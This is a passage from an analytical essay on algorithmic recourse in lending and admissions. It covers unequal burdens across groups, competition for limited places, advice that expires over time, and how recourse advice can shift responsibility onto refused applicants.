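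So fairer predictions don't guarantee fairer recourse, which agrees with the simulations by Bell and colleagues. But the increase from reweighting was small, at 0.0045. The distance measure averages the differences over all features on a scale from 0 to 1, so changing one yes-or-no entry in a file with 20 features adds 0.05, more than ten times as much. The formula also records a zero whenever the disadvantaged group has easier recourse, so random variation alone would produce a positive average. Variation was probably large in the German data, which contained only 14 refused people from the disadvantaged group.

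Cavus and Yardimci recommend a third method, preferential resampling, which duplicates or removes training examples near the boundary between acceptance and refusal. The case for it is weaker than they suggest. It reduced the disparity from 0.200 to 0.0925 in how far the recommended profiles overshot the pass mark, but the differences between methods on this measure were not statistically significant, and overshoot doesn't measure effort. On the Adult dataset, it made acceptance rates for men and women roughly equal, but women who deserved a favourable decision became 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to get one as men who did.

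The search method had a clearer effect on the disparity between groups than the type of model. One method finds the most similar accepted person in the data for each rejected person to copy, and it put significantly more of the burden on disadvantaged groups. People from a group with few members in the data may have to copy someone less similar to them. An evolutionary search, which can create new profiles, produced almost no disparity in distance or in the number of changes. A lender could therefore make its recourse look fairer by changing the search method, without reducing anyone's burden.

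Boxer et al. (2025) argue that a model trained without recourse in mind will often provide poor recourse, whichever search method generates the recommendations. They propose training models to provide reliable, accessible and fair recourse.

### What the datasets leave out

The main weakness of all this evidence is that nobody collected the data to study recourse. Bell and colleagues note that the best-known research uses Adult, German Credit and COMPAS (a set of US criminal records), or invented data. They know of no public dataset of real recourse, and even the standard example of a bank that tells refused applicants what to change "does not seem to exist outside of literature."

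The Adult dataset was designed to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When researchers use it to study recourse, the "favourable decision" is a prediction that someone is a high earner, and a "wrongly refused" person is a high earner whom the model misclassifies as a low earner. This is good enough for testing an algorithm, but the 4.56 and 3.01 in the MISOB results don't correspond to hours, dollars or anything else a person would have to spend.

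The credit datasets are closer to the subject, but they mostly compare different people at one point in time. They can show that accepted applicants have more savings than refused ones, but not how anyone built up those savings, how long it took or who helped. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about what people can change. In the study by Cavus and Yardimci, the software could not change a person's protected characteristic, and it found recourse for everyone it tried. The audits described earlier applied more rules about what can change, and found that every model left some refused applicants without recourse. Those applicants have no distance to include in an average.

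Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, say that nobody had seriously benchmarked the field's cost functions, either computationally or with people. They get the best results by learning costs from comparisons between changes, many of them made by a large language model instead of humans. This makes the data easier to collect, but a language model asked how hard it is to work overtime may well answer for a typical person, which brings back the problem that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano identified.

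In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications and found a similar gap. They propose that a fair system should leave every group equally able to understand and act on explanations, but report that no existing measure tests for this.

### Whether people prefer the nearest change

Distance might still be a reasonable stand-in for effort if people reliably preferred the advice that asks for the smallest change. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested whether they do, with 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted their own details to an imaginary lender, received a refusal two weeks later, and rated five plans based on the profiles of real people with higher incomes.

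Distance did not affect whether participants thought a plan reasonably explained the refusal. Some thought that very small changes couldn't be the real reason, and one responded to the suggestion of a university degree with "That's it?" But participants said they were most willing to carry out the plans with the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off. Distance may therefore be useful for identifying the easiest plans but of little use for judging which of two demanding plans is worse, which is the choice people far below the pass mark have to make.

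Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked 20 people to choose between pairs of plans for getting a loan. In each pair, one plan had the smaller distance, which treats all changes as equally hard, and the other was easier by the researchers' estimates of how hard each change is. Participants chose the plan with the smaller distance about 64 per cent of the time, so distance predicted their choices better than the researchers' estimates did. Participants also disagreed about which changes were hard. One ranked improving a credit score as the second-easiest of five changes, and another ranked it as the hardest.

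The researchers then interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. They used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how hard each person found each change. In the second, participants chose the plan estimated to be easier for them 80.2 per cent of the time. Many also had limits beyond which they rejected a plan outright. One said that raising their income by more than 20 per cent would mean changing jobs.

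In another survey, reported in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024), respondents sometimes preferred the more distant option because it seemed to offer a more detailed plan of action. They also seemed to judge subjectively how burdensome some changes would be. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) used a much smaller test, in which three undergraduate research assistants played users with assigned preferences.

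These studies support measuring the burden separately for each person rather than using the same distance measure for everyone, but they rely on what people say about imaginary refusals, not what they do after real ones. We also learn little from them about people with few resources, because Tominaga and colleagues recruited only people in paid work and excluded anyone who already had a loan, while Choudhury and colleagues recruited partly through student mailing lists at a US university. To compare the burden on different groups, researchers would need to follow real refused applicants, including those with debts and no job, and record the hours and money they spend and whether they are eventually accepted.

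## When many people follow the same advice

Suppose a college fills the 20 places on a course and rejects 100 other applicants. The lowest score it accepted was 70. The rejected applicants all scored 60, and all have the time and money to gain 10 points within a year, so the college advises each of them to reach 70 and reapply. A year later it has another 20 places. Assume for simplicity that nobody new applies and that the college breaks ties by drawing lots.

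| Applicants who reach 70 | Of these, accepted | Of these, refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 |

If everyone follows the advice, the college refuses 80 people who did exactly what it asked.

All 100 applicants can gain the 10 points in the same year without any conflict in their own lives, but they can't all have a place. So even a college that knew about every applicant's free hours, savings and relatives could give them all advice they could follow and still reject most of those who followed it.

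The standard formula doesn't capture this because it treats the model f as a fixed rule that applies to one profile at a time. When a college ranks applicants, whether one person's new profile succeeds depends on the other 99. More demanding advice doesn't help, because if the college told everyone to reach 75 and everyone did, it would still have only 20 places and would have to refuse 80 people.

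### Cohen's locked room

The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a similar situation in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983). Ten people are in a locked room with one key. Any of them can use it to leave, but the door lets only one person out and then locks for good. Nobody tries to leave. Each person is free to go, but only as long as the other nine stay. Cohen called this collective unfreedom.

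Cohen was responding to a defence of capitalism on which workers are free because any of them can leave the working class through hard work. He accepted that each worker was individually free to leave, because there were more ways out than workers trying to use them. But it doesn't follow that all workers could leave, and Cohen concluded that "the proletariat is collectively unfree, an imprisoned class". George Brenkert disputed the claim about individual freedom, and *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (Cohen, 1985) defended it.

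Cohen was writing about social class and did not propose applying the argument to recourse, which is a new step. The college applicants are like people in a room with 20 exits, one for each place. Suppose 15 of them reach 70 and get in. Any one of the others could have had a place too, so the college can truthfully tell any one of them "you could have done it".

Suppose the applicants complain together that the college will refuse 80 of them whatever they do. "You could have done it" doesn't answer this complaint, because it is true of each applicant only if most of the others don't do it. It may explain why one person has a place and another doesn't, but not why 80 people have none. To answer the applicants as a group, the college would have to defend the number of places or the way it allocates them. In a year when all 100 reach 70, the reply also fails for individuals, because the 80 who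 are refused reached 70 too.

### What Cohen's critics say

Gray (1988), in *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom*, argued that capitalist institutions promote freedom best. Gray's best-known objection is that a telephone network can't carry everyone's calls at once, but nobody thinks this makes its subscribers unfree as a class. So people don't necessarily lack freedom just because they can't all do something together.

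In the telephone example, someone who can't get a line can try again in ten minutes. Applicants to the college would be in a similar position if it offered 20 new places every month and nobody new applied. All 100 would get in within five months, and they could complain only about the delay. But if they had to prepare for a year and compete with newcomers each time, some might never get in.

*Does collective unfreedom matter?* (Schmidt, 2020) reviews several attempts by other critics to explain what is wrong in the locked room without saying that a group can be unfree. Frank Hindriks would call a group free or unfree only if it can make decisions as a group, which the refused applicants can't. Matthew Kramer points out that a prisoner can leave only by locking up nine others, and that this freedom is worth less than the freedom to leave without harming anyone. His point applies only weakly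 to the college, where a successful applicant displaces at most one other person and does nothing wrong.

Ian Carter's reply is more useful here. He holds that a worker who might leave the working class is still less free than someone born outside it, because the worker has to give up more to try and is less likely to succeed. Each of the 100 applicants can likewise complain individually that the college offered them a way in, but that taking its advice gives them a one-in-five chance if everyone else takes it too. This puts much of the collective complaint in terms that even a critic of Cohen could accept.

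Schmidt prefers to explain the locked room by the prisoners' power over each other, since any one of them could take away nearly all the others' freedom by leaving. College applicants don't have this kind of power, because each can take only one of the 20 places. The college has much more power, because it decides how many places to offer and can change its rule while people prepare. Schmidt describes workers who try to rise through education as similarly dependent on admissions officers, because good grades may not be enough if the officers are free to prefer applicants from the right background.

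### Advice that helps one person and hurts another

O'Brien and Kim (2021), in *Multi-Agent Algorithmic Recourse*, compare recourse to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other or stay silent. Their choices determine how many years come off each sentence, with the advised prisoner's reduction given first:

| | Other prisoner betrays | Other prisoner stays silent |
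|---|---|---|
| Advised prisoner betrays | 3.5 and 3.5 | 10 and 1 |
| Advised prisoner stays silent | 1 and 10 | 5 and 5 |

Suppose the advised prisoner is silent and the other one betrays. Following advice to betray raises the advised prisoner's reduction from 1 year to 3.5, so the advice is successful recourse by the usual standard. But it also cuts the other prisoner's reduction from 10 years to 3.5, and the total from 11 to 7. If both start out silent, betrayal is again the best advice for either of them, but if both follow it, each one's reduction falls from 5 years to 3.5.

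The college applicants face much the same problem if they care only about getting a place. Suppose each applicant values a place at 10 units and finds the year's work a burden of 1 unit. If nobody does the work, the college fills its 20 places by lottery, so each applicant can expect 0.2 × 10 = 2. If only one applicant does the work, that applicant gets 10 − 1 = 9. If everyone does it, each can expect 2 − 1 = 1, and an applicant who skipped it would get nothing. Each applicant is better off following the advice whatever the others do, but if they all follow it, each can expect half as much as if none had. The result improves if the work has other benefits, for instance if the applicants learn something they can use elsewhere.

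O'Brien and Kim propose two further requirements for advice. One is that it raise the total payoff for everyone affected, and the other is that it leave nobody worse off. They tested these on 3,294 single-round games from an experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma for money. When the advice considered only the advised player, 434 recommendations helped that player, but all of them hurt the opponent and lowered the total. When the advice had to leave nobody worse off, there was nothing to recommend. When it only had to raise the total, there were 2,860 recommendations, all of which hurt the person advised.

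The two counts add up to 3,294 because betrayal in these games always helps the player and lowers the players' combined payoff, so silent players get one kind of advice and betrayers get the other. The counts therefore reflect how the players had behaved and are weak evidence of how often real recourse harms other people. An adviser still faces a real dilemma. Talking 80 of the 100 applicants out of trying would save them a wasted year, but the adviser would first have to choose the 80.

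### Simulated competition for places

To study how such a contest develops, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated one over 50 rounds. They started with 100 applicants. In each round, the 10 with the highest scores got a place and left. The rest learned what they would have needed to reach the lowest winning score, and could act on this before the next round. Between 8 and 12 newcomers then joined, with the number fixed for each simulation. The researchers ran each version 20 times and measured:

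reliability = people who acted on advice, reached the last pass mark and got in ÷ people who acted on advice and reached the last pass mark

If 30 people reach the mark they were given and 12 of them get in, reliability is 40 per cent. For the college, reliability is 20 per cent when all 100 applicants follow the advice.

The pass mark stays the same only if the number of people who reach it, including newcomers, equals the number of places. If more people reach it, the mark rises or the college has to choose between people who tie. If fewer do, the mark falls. Fonseca and colleagues found that the mark was rarely stable.

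In the simplest version, people either did exactly what the advice said or did nothing. The pass mark hardly moved, but reliability tended to fall in every setting. Reliability was close to zero when each person had roughly an even chance or better of acting on the advice and at least nine newcomers joined each round. Part of the reason is that people who match the pass mark exactly tie with each other. A college that checked only whether its pass mark had changed would miss the fall in reliability.

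In another version, people could overshoot the target or fall short of it. When only eight or nine newcomers joined each round, the pass mark fell over time, so applicants could rely on the advice but did more work than they needed to. The advice was less reliable when people close to the mark were more likely to make the effort, because more of them crossed it at the same time.

The applicants in these simulations had two invented features, and the researchers chose how they would behave, so we can't infer from the results how reliable advice is at any actual college or bank. But an organisation could measure the main inputs, which are how many new people apply, how many reapply, and how much the reapplicants improve. Fonseca and colleagues suggest using these figures to tell applicants their chance of success if they make the changes by a certain date. That would be more honest than giving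 them only a target, though the chance depends partly on how many people the estimate encourages or discourages.

### Several lenders with limited places

People can often apply to more than one lender, so the total number of places matters less than whether they are in the right ones. Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi (2025), in *Your Recourse, My Loss?*, model applicants whom every lender has refused, and lenders who can each accept only a limited number of people. For each applicant and lender, they calculate the cost of the cheapest changes that would get the applicant accepted. They then turn the cost into a weight, which is 1 if no effort is needed and falls towards 0 as the cost rises:

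weight = e^(−γ × cost)

The number γ sets how strongly differences in cost affect the result. The weights give three totals:

- individual welfare = the sum of each applicant's highest weight, as if every lender had room for everyone
- social welfare = the highest total weight possible when each applicant gets at most one lender and no lender exceeds its limit
- welfare gap = individual welfare − social welfare

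Take three hypothetical applicants and two lenders. Lender A has one place and lender B has two.

| | Weight at lender A | Weight at lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If all three could have their first choice, Ada and Ben would go to lender A and Chloe to lender B, for an individual welfare of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. But A has room for only one of them. The best assignment sends Ben to A and the other two to B, for a social welfare of 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 2.1, which leaves a welfare gap of 0.3. Ada could qualify at A more easily than Ben, but she has to give it up because Ben would lose more by going to B.

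This example has enough places for everyone, and moving one place from B to A would close the gap. With only two places in total, the best arrangement puts both at A, for Ada and Ben, and still leaves a gap of 0.7 because Chloe gets nothing. The gap is always zero if each lender can take all the applicants.

Khotanlou and colleagues found the same pattern in larger tests with 200 applicants and 15 simulated lenders. There were as many places as applicants, but the researchers distributed the places unevenly among the lenders. The best assignment achieved 84.1 per cent of individual welfare on credit-card data and 83.2 per cent on the COMPAS criminal records. Moving places to the lenders that suited the applicants best raised both figures to 100 per cent, so the loss in these tests came entirely from how the places were distributed. With a penalty for moving places, the figures were 94.8 and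 93.1 per cent.

This probably understates the loss in practice, because the social welfare figure assumes that a central planner assigns people to lenders. Without one, Ada and Ben would both follow the advice that is easiest for them and prepare for lender A. If A accepts Ada, Ben gets nothing, even though B has an empty place. Total welfare is then 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. That is 0.8 below individual welfare, more than twice the 0.3 gap calculated with a planner. Ben could still apply to B, but he may have spent a year on changes that B doesn't reward.

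A planner who maximises the total may also leave the hardest cases with very little, so Khotanlou and colleagues tested a version that gives more importance to people with low weights. On the COMPAS data, this version raised the lowest weight among people who got a place from about 0.06 to 0.12 and reduced the total by only 3.4 per cent. That minimum excludes people who got no place, so it doesn't show whether the method helped those who were worst off.

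### Advice that expires

Advice can go out of date even without competition. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even if the lender never changes its model, because people's circumstances shift while they are following the advice. For example, prices may rise faster than wages, or there may be less work in winter.

Suppose an applicant is 10 points below a fixed pass mark, and the lender recommends changes worth 15 points, leaving a 5-point margin for error. If rising living costs take half a point a month off the applicant's score, the margin lasts ten months, and someone who needs a year to make the changes will fail. De Toni and colleagues prove that whatever fixed margin a lender chooses, some combination of trend and delay will use it up.

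The lender can't solve this just by recalculating the advice after an applicant has followed it, because the new changes would take time too. In the researchers' example, Alice is refused a loan and spends several years getting a degree. If the degree is no longer enough, the lender might tell her to raise her income by 10 per cent, and by the time she has done that, she may need something else.

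To see how quickly advice expires, the researchers added artificial trends to three datasets and compared a method that forecasts changes with others that don't. The methods learned from data up to step 50. The results for the loan dataset show the share of people for whom the recommended changes would still work:

| Time step | Best method without a forecast | Method with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
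| 50 | 92% | 82% |
| 60 | 65% | 89% |
| 70 | 66% | 84% |
| 100 | 39% | 72% |

The forecasting method did better on this dataset partly because it recommended changes to income, which was subject to the trend, while the other methods left income out. But its result at step 100 varied widely between runs. On the Adult census data, the best method without a forecast still worked for 97 per cent of people at step 100, so a forecast wasn't needed. On the COMPAS data, the forecasting method had fallen behind by step 100, at 78 per cent against 87 per cent, because it underestimated the trend. Forecasts help only if they are accurate, and accurate forecasts need records of the same people over time, which banks rarely make public.

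The lender's model stayed fixed in these experiments, but real lenders retrain their models, sometimes on data about people who followed earlier advice. Fonseca and colleagues describe simulations by Patrick Altmeyer and others in which repeated retraining on such data changed the pass mark significantly. For linear models, De Toni and colleagues show that a person's result can change more the more the model changes and the more the person's circumstances drift, so freezing the model would remove only the first of these risks.

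### When everyone can succeed

Applicants don't compete with each other if a lender has a fixed standard and enough money to lend to everyone who meets it. If such a bank approves everyone who scores at least 70, then 100 people who reach 70 will all get loans. A driving test works the same way, since one person's pass doesn't prevent anyone else from passing. Many consumer lenders may be close to this, because they earn interest on each loan that is repaid and so have a reason to accept everyone who meets their standard. Applicants do compete for places at selective universities and for single job vacancies, because not everyone who is qualified can be accepted.

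Even with a fixed standard, people may have to compete to make the recommended changes. One person can pay off a credit card without making it harder for others to do the same. But if the bank tells 100 people in a small town to raise their income, and local employers have only 20 better-paid jobs, most of those people will fail before they can reapply. Guarantors can also run out, since someone willing to back one friend's loan may not be able to back four. A bank that advises many people in one area could reduce this problem by recommending debt repayment rather than higher income when either would be enough and the applicant has money to repay with.

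## How advice to an individual shifts responsibility

In the small town with only 20 better-paid jobs, the bank advised 100 people to raise their income. A year later, most of them will earn no more, and each will have a letter explaining how they could have got the loan. They and their relatives may conclude that they didn't try hard enough. Several writers fear this result and argue that recourse moves responsibility from institutions to the people they refuse. But "responsibility" has several senses, and advice may shift it in only some of them.

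### Cause, blame, task and cost

A person may have caused an outcome, deserve blame for it, have the task of putting it right, or have to pay for it. Often all four are true of the same person. A driver who speeds through a red light and hits a parked car caused the damage, is at fault, has to report it and ought to pay. But some can be true without the others. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the death, and will feel this in a way that a bystander wouldn't, but nobody should blame him. Parents have the task of caring for a sick baby even though they didn't cause the illness.

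People separate these questions in experiments too. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) described an AI system that rejected a job applicant. When the system gave a sexist reason, participants blamed its developer and the employer more, but did not think either had a greater obligation to make sure the decision was correct. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that moral blame also differs from financial responsibility. It cites research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

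A recourse letter most obviously makes the applicant responsible for doing what it lists. The applicant usually has to pay for it as well, for example by paying for a course or repaying a debt. The letter can't change what caused the refusal, but it can change what people believe caused it, and the main dispute is about who is to blame for the refusal.

### The argument step by step

The case against recourse advice goes like this:

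1. A refusal has several causes, including the applicant's circumstances, the lender's rule, and conditions such as local wages and rents.
2. Recourse advice mentions only the causes that the applicant is supposed to be able to change.
3. People who hear that someone could have changed an outcome tend to hold that person responsible for it.
4. The advice therefore makes the refusal look like the applicant's responsibility, especially if they don't follow it.
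5. Often the applicant could not have followed it, or somebody else had more power over the outcome or a stronger duty to change it.
6. In those cases, the advice places responsibility on the wrong person.

Refusals clearly have several causes, but the advice focuses on what the applicant can change. This is partly because the standard formula searches only the applicant's possible actions and treats the lender's model as fixed, so its solution can never be that the lender should change its rule.

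*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* summarises a theory of blame by Bertram Malle and colleagues that gives some support to the psychological claim about how people react. On this theory, blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether the person was obliged to prevent it and could have done so. A flipset shows observers that the applicant could have prevented the outcome, but not that the applicant was obliged to, so the theory predicts blame only if people also think the applicant ought to have acted. Many people think that adults ought to manage their debts, but few think that anyone ought to get a master's degree.

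Blaming the applicant is clearly misplaced when the recommended changes cannot all be made, since nobody is at fault for not doing the impossible. This is harder to show when the applicant could have followed the advice.

### True advice that hides the reason

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh imagine a fire that leaves several flats in a building uninhabitable. The tenants want to know why it spread so fast. The fire chief has told the developer and the landlord that the main reason was flammable building materials, which broke the fire safety regulations. If the tenants learn this, they may be able to claim compensation for their damaged property, but they won't learn of anything they could have done themselves.

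A landlord who copied the recourse software would give them a different explanation. The fire wouldn't have spread if the tenants had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. This is also true, and the tenants could do it in their next flat. The two explanations suggest very different answers about responsibility:

| | Explanation about materials | Explanation about furniture |
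|---|---|---|
| Cause | Illegal building materials | The way tenants furnished their flats |
| Blame | Developer and landlord | Tenants |
| Task | Make the building safe | Furnish the next flat differently |
| Cost | Compensation from the developer or landlord | Lost belongings, and some fountains |

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh admit that the example is rather silly, but it shows that advice can be true and possible to follow and still be a bad explanation of why something happened. It shows less about lending, because the landlord or developer broke a rule that protects tenants, whereas a bank that turns down a risky borrower has usually broken no rule and has no general duty to lend. If the building had been safe and a tenant had left a candle burning under a curtain, advice about candles would have been appropriate.

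We can't tell whether advice deflects responsibility until we know who was at fault. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that designers of recourse methods skip this question by assuming that the system is fair and reliable and looking only for what the applicant can do.

Their loan case is more realistic. The 65-year-old described earlier could have got the loan with less debt and a higher income, or by being five to ten years younger. Age counted most in the model's decision, and the younger profile is the closest to the applicant's own that the model would accept. Recourse software excludes that profile because nobody can get younger. The bank then sends advice about debt and income, so the applicant reasonably assumes that the refusal was about money.

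Advice that mentions only an applicant's debt could hide a legal claim. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars a credit-scoring system from counting age against an applicant who is 62 or older. If a system did so, an applicant who had heard only about debt would have no reason to consult a lawyer.

However, the same law requires US lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, so a letter that mentioned only debt would break it. The hidden-age case is therefore a strong objection to replacing reasons with advice, but a much weaker one to giving both. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept this, and would let a bank send recommendations as long as it also explains the main reason for its decision.

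A single refusal can have thousands of true counterfactuals, so a bank has a lot of freedom in what to tell the applicant, even if it says nothing false. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the misuse of this freedom "explanation hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers make choices about their data and analysis until they get a publishable result. A company could similarly keep searching until it found a counterfactual that hid the bias in its model. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) expresses doubt that explaining the main reason for a decision would be enough for someone who wants to contest it. The same counterfactual may help one person challenge a decision and be useless to another, so it is unclear which ones the bank should have to disclose.

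### Guilt and a false sense of control

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano warn that recommending something as onerous as the would-be pilot's eye operation suggests that people who don't do it "have only themselves to blame". Making people feel guilty for missing a standard that nobody could reasonably expect them to reach would also damage the trust that recourse is supposed to create.

They link this kind of self-blame to research by the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton on rising deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide among middle-aged white Americans. This is a big leap, because Case and Deaton did not test whether refusals, or advice about them, led anyone to blame themselves. The warning still holds without this link, because making someone feel guilty for no good reason is bad even if their health doesn't suffer.

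At the end of their paper, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano return to the problem and ask whether people who neglect an opportunity for recourse have only themselves to blame. They say they take the concern seriously, but they never say whether someone who ignores good advice is at fault. Their reply is mainly that society can reduce insecurity and improve recourse at the same time.

Budde and colleagues fear that people will be blamed for failing to reverse a decision when nobody gave them an option they could carry out. If some social groups have fewer such options, the resulting inequality could look like individual failures. This is a prediction, since their simulations measured the cost, validity and plausibility of recommendations, not blame.

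*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) describes in more detail how explanations could shift blame. It starts from the idea that people are responsible for what an automated system does only if they have "meaningful human control" over it. Such control requires, among other things, that somebody understands what the system can do and what effects it has. Explanations are meant to give this kind of understanding to the people the system judges, so an observer might think that a refused applicant who now knows what would change the decision has some control over it and shares responsibility for it.

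Lima and colleagues argue that this control is not meaningful. The explanation may misrepresent how the model works, and even people with a background in AI misuse such explanations. An accurate explanation may still be useless, as when a bank tells someone without assets that they don't have enough collateral. The applicant also has no say in what the model takes into account.

The designer does have a say in the decision, and also chooses what the explanation includes. Lima and colleagues think that designers could use this power to emphasise the applicant's part in the decision and obscure their own. They compare this to "dark patterns", features of websites and apps that trick people into acting against their own interests. They add that designers could shift blame to the software, because a system that gives reasons can seem like an agent that deserves it. They don't claim that designers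 should always bear sole responsibility, and note that applicants can abuse explanations too.

The weak point in this account is the assumption that people will think an applicant who knows what would change the decision also controls it. An applicant told they need $50,000 less debt may feel less in control than before. Advice that looks easy to follow is more likely to create an impression of control, so the risk is probably greatest when the changes look easy to outsiders but aren't easy for the applicant.

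### When nobody breaks a rule

The landlord in the fire example has something to hide, and so may the bank that counts age against an applicant. Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone has followed the rules. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave an example in her 2011 book *Responsibility for Justice*. Sandy, a single mother with two children, has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building and plans to convert it. She can't find anything affordable near the suburban shopping mall where she works, so she buys a car so that she can live further away. She eventually finds a small flat she can just afford, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She has spent her savings on the car, so she and her children now face homelessness.

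Nobody Sandy deals with has broken a rule or treated her badly. The developer is entitled to convert the building, and the landlord asks everyone for the same deposit. But her situation is more than bad luck, because planning rules, wages, transport, and many people's ordinary decisions about where to live and invest have put a whole group of people at risk of losing their homes. Young calls this structural injustice, which occurs when social processes expose large groups to deprivation or domination while giving other people more opportunities, even though most of those involved act within accepted rules.

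A flipset for Sandy would be easy to write: "If you hadn't bought a car, you would have had the deposit." This is true, although she couldn't have got to work from the new flat without the car. Young separates why Sandy in particular faces homelessness from why so many people could easily face it. The car purchase helps to explain only Sandy's case. If she had kept her savings and taken the flat, another family might have gone without one.

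Sullivan and Kasirzadeh make a similar complaint about telling a teacher that they would have got a loan if they were an engineer. The advice leaves out discrimination by employers, a shortage of engineering jobs, and barriers to retraining. They also suggest that policing practices are partly responsible for the scores produced by COMPAS, US software that predicts whether people will be arrested again. If police patrol one neighbourhood far more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. Advising one of them to get arrested less would present the effect of the patrols as a result of personal conduct.

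In *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, Kasirzadeh (2022) adapts Young's example to algorithms. Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two, lives in a city where a large technology company has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and charge more. She applies for a bank loan and gets the maximum amount because the company has designed the loan software to satisfy a fairness measure. She will probably end up deep in debt because she still can't afford the rents.

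Mandy got the decision she wanted, so her case shows that even successful recourse can leave the underlying problem in place. But it is a less pure example of structural injustice than Sandy's, because one powerful company did much to create Mandy's problem and could do much to reduce it. We therefore don't need a special theory of structural injustice to say who should act.

For cases without such a company, Young proposes that everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares the task of changing it, whether or not they are to blame. How much each should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change, and their ability to act with others. A large lender has considerable power over who gets credit. Young also gives a share of the task to people in Sandy's position, because they have the greatest interest in change. But their share is to join others in pressing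 for better housing, which is very different from having to find three months' rent alone.

### When having had a choice weakens a complaint

A lender might say that an applicant who had a way to get the loan and didn't use it has little to complain about. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon discussed this kind of reply in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a city that has to dig up hazardous waste and move it somewhere safer, which will release harmful chemicals into the air. The city takes precautions, fences off the site and warns residents to stay away. One curious resident goes to look, and the chemicals injure her.

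Scanlon thinks that she has no valid complaint against the city because it had done enough to protect her, and part of that protection was the chance to avoid the danger just by staying away. His explanation differs from what he calls the forfeiture view, on which she has no valid complaint because she knowingly took the risk and so gave up her claim.

This explanation is part of his "value of choice" account. People have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, partly because they usually know best what they want. But the value of a choice depends on the conditions in which they make it, including what they know and what the alternatives are. So a person must have had a good enough option, not just any option, given how hard it would have been for others to offer a better one. If residents could have avoided the chemicals only by moving away for a year at their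 own expense, those who stayed would have had a much stronger complaint.

On this account, the two loan applicants described earlier have different grounds for complaint, even though their files were identical. The one with more time and money could make all the recommended changes. If the lender's standard is fair and the advice is reliable, this applicant has little reason to complain about losing the loan after ignoring the advice. The other applicant couldn't make all the changes, so the letter doesn't weaken their complaint.

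A third applicant might manage the changes only by sleeping an hour less every night for a year. Whether this poor option weakens their complaint depends partly on what the lender could have done instead. If six more months would have made the plan bearable and cost the lender almost nothing, the lender hasn't done enough. If any easier standard would have led to many more defaults, the lender has a better defence. The tenants in the fire also had a poor option, the fountain walls, but that doesn't help the landlord because the law already required a safe building.

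One might object that this account pays too little attention to what people do. Suppose two applicants get the same good advice, and one works hard for a year and just misses the target while the other ignores it. They had equally good options, so the account seems to give them the same complaint. Part of the answer is that the first applicant spent time and money following the lender's advice. If the advice was wrong, or the lender changed its rule during the year, this applicant has a complaint that the other doesn't. If the advice was sound and the applicant fell short, we may admire them more, but that doesn't mean the lender owes them a loan.

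Scanlon also separates what people owe each other from whether they are to blame. A resident who forgot the warning and walked past the site may deserve hardly any criticism, yet have no claim against a city that did everything it reasonably could. Someone who was careless with money may still be entitled to fair treatment by a bank. "You had the chance" is therefore at most a reason for the applicant to bear the consequences of the refusal, and doesn't show that they did anything wrong.

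### Whether advice changes whom people blame

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether recourse advice changes how much observers blame a refused applicant or how much applicants blame themselves. Lima and colleagues' 2022 paper on false control bases its argument on studies of related questions and reports no test of its own.

In a 2023 experiment, Lima and colleagues told 209 people in the United States about Taylor, a junior software developer whose job application an AI system had rejected. The system gave either no explanation or one of two reasons: that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, or that she was a woman. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the employer deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

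The explanation about experience did not significantly change the blame for the system, the developer or the employer. The sexist explanation increased the blame for the developer and the employer, but not for the system. In a second experiment, with 406 people, a hospital's system wrongly treated a woman with heart attack symptoms as a non-urgent case. Again, an ordinary explanation did not significantly change the blame for the developer or the hospital compared with no explanation.

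These results count somewhat against the idea that an institution can escape blame just by explaining itself. But the researchers didn't ask how much blame Taylor deserved, so we don't know whether participants thought worse of her after hearing that she lacked experience. People could blame an applicant more without blaming the employer less. The explanation also gave a reason for the rejection but no instructions for reversing it. And the researchers designed the samples to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed small ones. In an earlier experiment that they cite, people did blame the users of a machine less when it explained its mistake.

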